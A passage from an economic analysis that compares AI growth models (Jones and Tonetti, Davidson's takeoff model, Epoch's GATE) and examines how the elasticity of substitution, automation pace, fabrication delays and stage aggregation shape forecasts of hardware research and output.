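| Machines' lead over people, percentage points a year | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Productivity growth lost without new automation | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

A loss of more than 100% means productivity would have fallen. The estimates are sensitive to the elasticity, but halving the automation rate changes the first row even more. That is a concern because the automation rate comes from a language model's judgements about the history of each task. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise to check its consistency.

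They chose 0.3 partly because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1, and the elasticity between fixed tasks should be lower still. The capital-labour estimates include the effect of companies automating more tasks when wages rise. They also point out that computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if computers and other inputs are complements. AI companies, however, have spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, so an elasticity that fits the whole economy may not fit AI or chip research.

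### What unlimited AI labour would do to output

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the earlier formula for the ceiling on research with fixed equipment, applied to the whole economy. It gives the following results for three sets of tasks.

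| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, one third of GDP | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.38 |
| 95% of all tasks | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

The elasticity makes little difference to forecasts when the automated share of tasks is small, but a huge difference when only a few tasks remain to be automated. At the preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

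Davidson's ceiling of six times present GDP is much higher than Jones and Tonetti's 1.2-fold gain, partly because he assigns half of all tasks to capital, while they leave two thirds of the economy unchanged. But most of the gap comes from the elasticity of substitution. With the elasticity implied by Davidson's ceiling, about 0.72, Jones and Tonetti's gain would rise to 2.9-fold. With his 50% share and their own elasticity, it would rise only to about 1.35-fold.

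### Why growth accelerates so slowly

In the full simulation, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti run this with two sets of numbers. The first continues the historical trend in American private business, where machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The second assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the difference has been 9.5 points a year.

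With the private-business numbers, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The results look the same for about 75 years whether people keep a few tasks forever or machines eventually take over all of them.

With the computer-industry numbers, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

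The task elasticity is 0.3 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference between them. The cases differ in how much research improves machines. A 1% increase in research input eventually makes machines about 1.4% more productive in the private-business case and about 3.3% more productive in the computer case. Research also makes people slightly more productive, by the same amount in both cases. The earlier estimate for chips is higher still, at about 5, but it measures computing performance per dollar, not the productivity of machines at every kind of task.

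But the low elasticity helps explain why the acceleration is slow in both. When capital's share of income is stable and other improvements have faded, income per person grows at roughly h + x/(1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti set h at 0.5% a year. For growth to reach 5%, machines would have to take over about 3.2% of the remaining human tasks each year, nearly twice the historical rate. For growth to reach 10%, the figure would be about 6.7%. Improving machines at tasks they already do has little effect by itself, because those tasks make up a shrinking share of production costs.

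The same expression helps determine whether growth eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti define a measure of feedback, Φ, that works like the sum in the explosion condition discussed earlier. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. They give the approximation

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/g_Y

where g_Y is the initial growth rate of total output, 3%. They don't repeat their simulations with other elasticities, but this formula gives a rough idea of what would happen if the other numbers stayed the same.

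| Task elasticity | Φ with private-business automation, x = 1.7% | Φ with computer-industry automation, x = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

With automation at the private-business rate, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 changes long-run growth from very fast but steady to explosive. With automation at the computer-industry rate, growth explodes at any of the three elasticities. In the paper's own computer-industry simulation, Φ is about 2, yet machines take roughly 40 years to remove enough of the weak links for growth to explode.

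None of this tests hardware research. The computer-industry case applies that industry's pace of improvement to the entire economy. Research in the model uses the same final output that consumers buy, so goods and research share a single automation process, and the model has no separate elasticity for chip laboratories.

### Investment and adjustment costs in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* model focuses more on how fast companies can build things. It has three connected parts. The first turns investment in chips, factories, data centres and research into effective compute. The second determines how many tasks AI can do with that compute, and how many AI workers are available for each. The third combines human and AI labour with other capital to produce output, and reinvests some of it.

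As in the other models, AI can do an increasing share of tasks, but the remaining tasks may limit output. Users choose how strongly AI and human work depend on each other. They also choose between two extreme assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over. Either these workers all move smoothly to other tasks, or they leave the workforce for good.

The assumption about whether people can retrain and move to other tasks can matter as much as the elasticity. In the earlier example with half the tasks automated, letting people move raised the increase in cognitive work from twofold to 3.9-fold. Getting the same result without letting them move would require raising the task elasticity from 0.5 to about 0.71.

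*GATE* separates chips and the factories that make them from the rest of the capital stock, and adds adjustment costs to both. These costs make rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion, because building ten chip factories at once is harder than building them one after another. Users can also include a resource that investment can't increase, such as land.

These costs limit how quickly companies can relieve an equipment shortage. Suppose AI raises cognitive work in a chip laboratory tenfold, the equipment share is 30% and the equipment elasticity is 0.5. If equipment stays fixed, the research input rises 2.7-fold. If equipment instead grows by 10% a year for five years, the gain reaches 3.9-fold, and at 30% a year it reaches 6.6-fold. Raising the elasticity to 0.8 while keeping equipment fixed would give only 4.3-fold. Over five years, how fast companies add equipment could therefore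 matter more than the elasticity.

That example isn't a result from *GATE*, which models hardware research as an investment that improves chips. The adjustable settings its developers highlight include the returns to research, the limits of hardware efficiency and the requirements for full automation, but not the elasticity of substitution between laboratory equipment and thinking. Changing how well AI and human work complement each other would test the task elasticity instead.

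The developers offer the model as a tool for comparing scenarios, so its growth path depends on what the user selects. It calculates the investment plan that a single well-informed planner would choose, but real companies compete and may invest too little in research that also benefits their rivals. One optional setting accounts for this underinvestment. Another accounts for investors' uncertainty about how much compute will be needed for automation, which could make them invest more cautiously. The model leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI.

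### Three effects that are easy to confuse

The equipment elasticity in hardware research affects how quickly chips improve, and so how soon AI labour becomes abundant, but it has little direct effect on what abundant AI labour is worth. In Davidson's model, for example, a lower equipment elasticity would reduce his 100-fold ceiling on hardware research but leave his sixfold ceiling on GDP unchanged, because he already assumes unlimited AI workers when calculating the GDP ceiling.

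The elasticity in goods production largely determines how much output rises once AI labour is plentiful. It affects chip research only indirectly, through the money available for laboratories and computing. GDP could therefore grow slowly while chips improve very fast. Slow economic growth would be much weaker evidence that chip companies lack equipment than the price and performance of new chips.

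The pace of automation determines when either elasticity starts to matter. In the Full Takeoff Model, that pace depends mainly on how much computation automation requires, which is why Davidson ranks the two training requirements first. In Jones and Tonetti's model, pace and elasticity appear together in x/(1 − σ), so faster automation can have the same effect on growth as easier substitution. At σ = 0.3, automating 2.4% of the remaining tasks each year adds as much growth as automating 1.7% at σ = 0.5.

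The table brings together the published tests, along with the bound and the approximation derived above.

| Model | Parameter changed | Range | Effect on growth or timing | Does it isolate the equipment elasticity in hardware research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Computation needed for full automation | Median lowered 100,000-fold | Full automation about 10 years earlier; takeoff falls from 2.9 to 1.7 years | No |
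| Full Takeoff Model | Duplication exponent | 0.7 to 0.1 | Full automation 5 years later at best-guess settings | No |
| Full Takeoff Model | Returns to software research | Conservative to aggressive | Fourth most important for takeoff speed; no figure in the ranking | No |
| Full Takeoff Model | Elasticity between equipment and cognitive work in hardware research | Conservative to aggressive | Outside the top seven; even an elasticity of 0 would add less than 7 years to the best-guess takeoff | Yes, but the ranking gives no effect size |
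| Full Takeoff Model | Elasticity between capital and cognitive work in goods production | Conservative to aggressive | Outside the top seven | No |
| Full Takeoff Model | Task elasticity in research, with two other changes | 0.67 to 0.44 | Slower takeoff no longer brings earlier full automation | No |
| Jones and Tonetti, fixed set of automated tasks | Task elasticity | 0.25 to 0.75 | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work rises from 14% to 238% of GDP | No such parameter |
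| Jones and Tonetti, simulation | Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 to 9.5 percentage points | From 2.5% growth in 2075 to infinite income around 2060 | No such parameter |
| Jones and Tonetti, approximation | Task elasticity | 0.1 to 0.5 | Φ rises from 0.80 to 1.30 at the private-business automation rate | No such parameter |
| *GATE* | Complementarity of AI and human work | Chosen by the user | Depends on the scenario | No |

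## Can a single constant elasticity describe hardware research?

The calculations so far have used the same elasticity for the first month as for the twentieth year, and for a doubling of cognitive work as for a millionfold increase. In real laboratories, the elasticity probably varies with both time and the amount of cognitive work. Engineers can change their methods if they have time, substitution may get easier or harder as AI labour increases, and a wafer takes months to make no matter how many engineers are waiting for it.

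### Changing methods takes time

In any given month, a process team has to work with its existing tools and test plan. Extra AI engineers can study the measurements more closely, but they can do little to reduce the number of wafers the plan requires. Over several years, the team could redesign its experiments around simulation and buy instruments that get more information from each wafer.

Suppose the team knows three methods for getting one reliable result.

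| Method | Test wafers | Engineer-days |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly trial and error | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed | 50 | 200 |
| Mostly simulation | 25 | 400 |

Each method needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so the elasticity is zero as long as the team sticks to one method. A team with 100 wafers and 100 engineer-days gets one result by trial and error. With the same wafers and 400 engineer-days, it still gets one result by trial and error, but switching to the mixed method gives two. With 1,600 engineer-days, switching to simulation gives four.

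With the number of wafers fixed, results therefore rise with the square root of cognitive work, as in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. Let F be the number of results, K the number of wafers and C the number of engineer-days. Let a be the results per wafer and b the results per engineer-day. The product ab is the same for all three methods. A team that wastes neither input chooses the method for which aK = bC = F, so F² = ab × KC, and F is proportional to K^0.5 × C^0.5. The elasticity of substitution across the three methods is therefore 1, although it is zero within each method.

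León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019) prove a more general version in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*. In their model, companies choose from a range of technologies, some of which make better use of capital and others of labour, and switching is costly. The long-run elasticity is higher than the short-run one, provided the best choice is not at the extreme end of the range. The size of the difference depends on the shape of the range. In the example above, each halving of wafers doubles the engineering. If the second halving quadrupled it instead, the long-run elasticity would be between 0 and 1.

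Economists often assume a long-run elasticity of exactly 1, partly because of a 2005 model by Chad Jones. In his model, companies discover technologies at random and use the best one they have found. The long-run elasticity is 1 if the discoveries follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are far better than the rest, and if how well a technology uses capital is independent of how well it uses labour. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, drops the independence assumption and derives a wider family of functions, including CES functions with other elasticities. So the theory gives good reason to expect more substitution in the long run, but doesn't establish how much.

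The best-documented case of this is energy. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, find an elasticity close to zero between fossil energy and the other inputs in annual American data. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, companies couldn't quickly use less, so energy's share of output jumped too. Energy-saving technology, which had barely improved for decades, then began to advance rapidly. Energy and climate models with five-year steps use elasticities of around 0.5. Hassler and colleagues expect fossil energy's share to settle below 10% in the very long run, whereas without energy-saving research it would eventually approach 100%.

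In hardware research, the short-run and long-run effects of adding cognitive work could differ greatly. Suppose cognitive work increases a hundredfold, equipment is fixed and has a 30% share, and the elasticity is 0.2 at first and 0.8 once the team has changed its methods. The research input would rise by only 35% at first but eventually reach 13.5 times its original level. A forecaster who used 0.8 throughout would predict the eventual level correctly but overestimate the research input in the first months by a factor of ten.

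How long the change takes is a separate question. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, whereas economies usually need years or decades. That may be plausible for software, but in a chip laboratory engineers would still have to build the new instruments and check the simulators against real wafers, even if AI planned the new methods just as quickly.

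### Is long-run substitution really automation?

The usual evidence for a long-run elasticity near 1 is that capital and labour have long received fairly stable shares of income, although capital has grown much faster than labour. Jones and Liu (2022) offer another explanation in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*. In their model, the elasticity always stays below 1. Capital's share falls when machines improve at the tasks they already do and rises when they take over new tasks. If both happen at the same rate, the share stays constant.

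Computers are their main example. Computing speed has increased about 10^11-fold since the Second World War, which should have made computers a negligible part of the economy if they were a complement to everything else. But investment in computing has stayed high, and Jones and Liu attribute this to computers taking over more and more tasks. (Jones and Tonetti, who measured computers' share of income instead of investment, found a decline since 2000, so the balance may not have been exact.)

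The same thing could happen with test wafers. When a simulation replaces a physical trial, a forecaster could describe this as a higher equipment elasticity, or as a task moving from equipment to cognitive work while the elasticity stays the same. The second description shows more clearly what would have to happen. At an elasticity of 0.5 and a 30% equipment share, simulating half of the tasks that now need equipment would raise the ceiling on research from 3.3 times its present level to 6.7 times if the freed machines stood idle, and to 13.3 times if all of them could be used for the remaining tasks. The forecaster then has to estimate how many physical tests simulation can replace, and engineers know more about that than about elasticities.

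### Far outside the data

Forethought calls it "truly heroic" to apply elasticities estimated from roughly twofold changes in the input ratio to changes of several orders of magnitude. It adds that economists like the CES formula more for its theoretical convenience than for any evidence that it has the right shape.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the elasticity is 0.8 until cognitive work has risen tenfold, with equipment fixed and a 30% share at the start. The elasticity then falls to 0.5, stays at 0.8 or rises to 1.

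| Increase in cognitive work | Falls to 0.5 | Stays at 0.8 | Rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 31 | 59 |
| 1 million times | 10 | 93 | 3,000 |

Even with perfect data on the first tenfold increase, we couldn't distinguish these three cases. The choice of formula matters in growth models too. Gómez (2020) compares economies that start out identical but have different production functions, and finds that long-run growth is lower with a CES function than with two alternatives in which the elasticity varies.

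One reason to expect substitution to get harder is that engineers would presumably eliminate the least useful experiments first. Some test wafers only repeat what a careful analysis of old data would have shown. Others are needed to measure how a new material behaves, which engineers can't work out from old data that don't contain the answer. As cognitive work grows, a larger share of the remaining experiments would be of the second kind.

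Benjamin Jones looks for evidence in research tasks that have already improved by many orders of magnitude. He says inverting a single large matrix by hand for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not advanced nearly that fast, so other tasks must be holding it back. He also cites a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covers hundreds of scientific and technical fields and implies a typical elasticity of about 0.5.

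This evidence bears on the task elasticity more than on the equipment elasticity. Calculation is one cognitive task among many, and the study with Ahmadpoor compared the contributions of different people, not those of people and machines. If AI improved every cognitive task at once, the bottleneck that Jones describes in economics might largely disappear. A field whose researchers suddenly had much more of every kind of thinking but no new instruments would be more informative, but there has never been one.

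The opposite case is that abundant intelligence would find substitutes that nobody has yet paid to look for. The history of energy supports this, since companies made little effort to save fuel while it was cheap. Test wafers are expensive, but so are the engineers who would have to find ways to use fewer. If AI made engineering nearly free while wafers stayed scarce, almost all the remaining gains would come from saving wafers. In a related growth model by Kemnitz and Knoblach, companies do research to find technologies with a higher elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. But they eventually stop, because once capital is plentiful, a further increase is no longer worth its cost.

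Forethought makes a broader version of this argument about AI research. A CES function with a low elasticity assumes that the scarcest input limits research as a whole, but there may be several routes to better AI, and researchers need only one that doesn't depend heavily on that input. In the extreme case, an unlimited number of AI systems could work through the arithmetic of an experiment themselves, without using the computers reserved for experiments. Forethought acknowledges that this would never be practical, but it shows that no fixed ceiling can be strictly correct for computing.

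That extreme argument is weaker for chips. A perfect simulation of a computation gives the same answer as the computation itself, but a simulation of a wafer is only as accurate as its physics and the measurements it uses from the machines. The argument about several routes applies better to chips, because companies can improve performance per dollar through architecture and circuit design as well as through the manufacturing process. How much this helps depends on how far a better design can make up for an old process.

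### Waiting for wafers

Suppose a chip team needs nine months to design a chip and three months to have it made, and must see the finished chip before starting the next design. It therefore completes one round a year. If AI makes design ten times faster, design takes 0.9 months and each round takes 3.9 months, so the team completes about 3.1 rounds a year. Even if design took no time, the team could complete only four rounds a year.

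A CES function with an elasticity of 0.5 also gives 3.1 if fabrication has a weight of 25%, its share of the original time, because the function then has the same form as Amdahl's law. But the two no longer match when the company buys a second set of fabrication machines.

| Calculation | Design 10 times faster | Twice the equipment as well |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-month fabrication | 3.1 | 3.1 |
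| CES, elasticity 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| CES, elasticity 0.8 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 5.6 | 6.7 |

In the CES function, adding machines relieves the shortage, but if fabrication takes a fixed time, more machines can't make the next round start sooner. The CES function also weights equipment by its share of research spending, whereas the effect of a fixed delay depends on fabrication's share of the time. A cheap step that takes three months can hold up a project more than an expensive one that takes a day.

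The team could start the next design before the last chip comes back. It could then send a new design to the factory nearly every month, but each would be based on results from about three designs earlier. This works well if the designs are for testing separate questions and badly if each one depends on the results of the last.

Standard growth models leave out this limit on parallel work. Trammell points out in his essay for Epoch AI that they assume doubling the number of effective researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

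Delays also change how a feedback loop behaves. In the earlier case, AI does all the cognitive work in hardware research, equipment is fixed, the elasticity is 1, and chip performance per dollar becomes infinite after a little over five years. If a better design takes a year to reach the data centres where AI workers run, performance per dollar stays finite at every date. The number of AI workers during each year then depends only on chips designed at least a year earlier. That number is finite, so progress during the year is finite too.

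A one-year delay removes the mathematical singularity, but in practice it only postpones the steepest growth by a few years. By a rough calculation, chips would be about 11 times as good after five years with the delay, and nearly 180 times as good without it. After eight years, even with the delay, they would be about 600 times as good, and progress would still be accelerating.

Building new factories takes longer than making a wafer. Suppose investment in research equipment doubles every year, but a new laboratory takes three years to build and equip. The equipment that arrives this year reflects investment from three years ago, which was only an eighth of this year's. If investment instead grew by 5% a year, investment three years ago would have been only 14% below this year's. Models that have worked well in an economy with slow, steady growth can therefore make large errors when growth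 is explosive, even if their elasticities are correct.

### Combining design and process development

An overall elasticity for hardware research is an average over stages that differ a lot, and the weights in that average change as cognitive work becomes cheaper.

Suppose a company spends half its research budget on design and half on process development. Equipment accounts for 10% of costs in design, where the elasticity is 2, and 50% in process development, where the elasticity is 0.5. Equipment then makes up 30% of total costs, as in the earlier examples. A third elasticity, ε, measures how well better designs can make up for a worse process, and vice versa.

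If the company always chooses the cheapest mix, the overall elasticity is a weighted average of all three:

σ = w_D × 2 + w_P × 0.5 + w_B × ε

Each stage's weight is its share of spending multiplied by s_i(1 − s_i)/(s(1 − s)), where s_i is equipment's share of costs in that stage and s is its share overall. The remaining weight, w_B, goes to substitution between the stages, and grows as equipment's share of costs differs more between them. Economists use the same method to calculate a whole industry's elasticity from those of individual factories.

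The initial weights are 0.21 for design, 0.60 for process development and 0.19 for substitution between them. The table shows how the overall elasticity changes when cognitive work gets cheaper and the price of equipment stays the same.

| Price of cognitive work | Overall elasticity if ε = 0.5 | Overall elasticity if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| One tenth | 0.52 | 1.20 |
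| One hundredth | 0.50 | 1.40 |

The high elasticity within design soon stops mattering, because design ends up with almost no equipment left to replace. The overall elasticity then depends mostly on ε. If a better design can't make up for an old process, process development takes a growing share of the budget (84% by the last row) and the overall elasticity falls to that of the process stage. If it can make up for one, the company shifts its efforts towards design, and the overall elasticity rises.

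This makes ε one of the most important unknowns in hardware research, and nobody seems to have estimated it for chips. AI chips have improved through new architectures and number formats as well as smaller transistors, which suggests some substitution between the stages. But designers have usually had a better manufacturing process every few years, so the record doesn't show how long they could have kept improving chips without one.

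Benjamin Jones finds a similar effect when he divides research machines into types. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a third of spending on non-labour inputs, making all of those inputs infinitely productive would speed up research 2.25-fold. If AI can improve only half of them, and the rest are inputs such as telescopes, buildings and materials, the speed-up is only 1.44-fold.

### Why modellers still use CES

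Whitfill and Wu list the CES form among their study's simplifying assumptions, and most modellers would probably say the same of their own work. The practical defence of CES is that a more realistic formula needs more numbers, and hardly any data exist for hardware research. With a CES function, a modeller has to guess only one cost share and one elasticity, which readers can easily replace with their own guesses. The two-stage example above needs six numbers, and the most important of them is unknown.

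A single CES function may also be accurate enough for moderate changes. In the version of the example with ε = 0.5, cutting the price of cognitive work to a tenth makes a dollar buy 4.1 times as much research. A CES function with the starting elasticity of 0.82 gives 4.5 times, a small error next to the other uncertainties. At a hundredth of the price, the example gives 9.3 times and the CES function gives 16. The CES function fails completely only as the price approaches zero, where its limit is more than 800 times and the example's is 16.

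Forethought uses a similar argument to defend its own forecasts of software progress. It argues that within its preferred range of 0.83 to 1, the choice of elasticity makes little difference until cognitive work has grown by several orders of magnitude. This somewhat understates the difference. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in cognitive work raises the research input 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. However, a threefold difference is still modest by the standards of these forecasts.

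Modellers can also keep the CES formula and add flexibility elsewhere in the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* holds the task elasticity constant below 1 but lets the share of tasks that only people can do shrink as AI improves. A model of hardware research could let the share of tests that need real wafers shrink in the same way. León-Ledesma and Satchi use a CES function for the short run and add a costly choice of technology for the long run, partly because Chad Jones's more detailed account of individual discoveries is hard to simulate in standard economic models.

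Delays need to be modelled separately, because no value of the elasticity can represent them once equipment is allowed to grow. A modeller can add a minimum time for each round of research and a lag between paying for a laboratory and using it, like the lag that Davidson's model already includes for the start of chip production. Companies know both times reasonably well from experience, but no one knows the elasticity that well.
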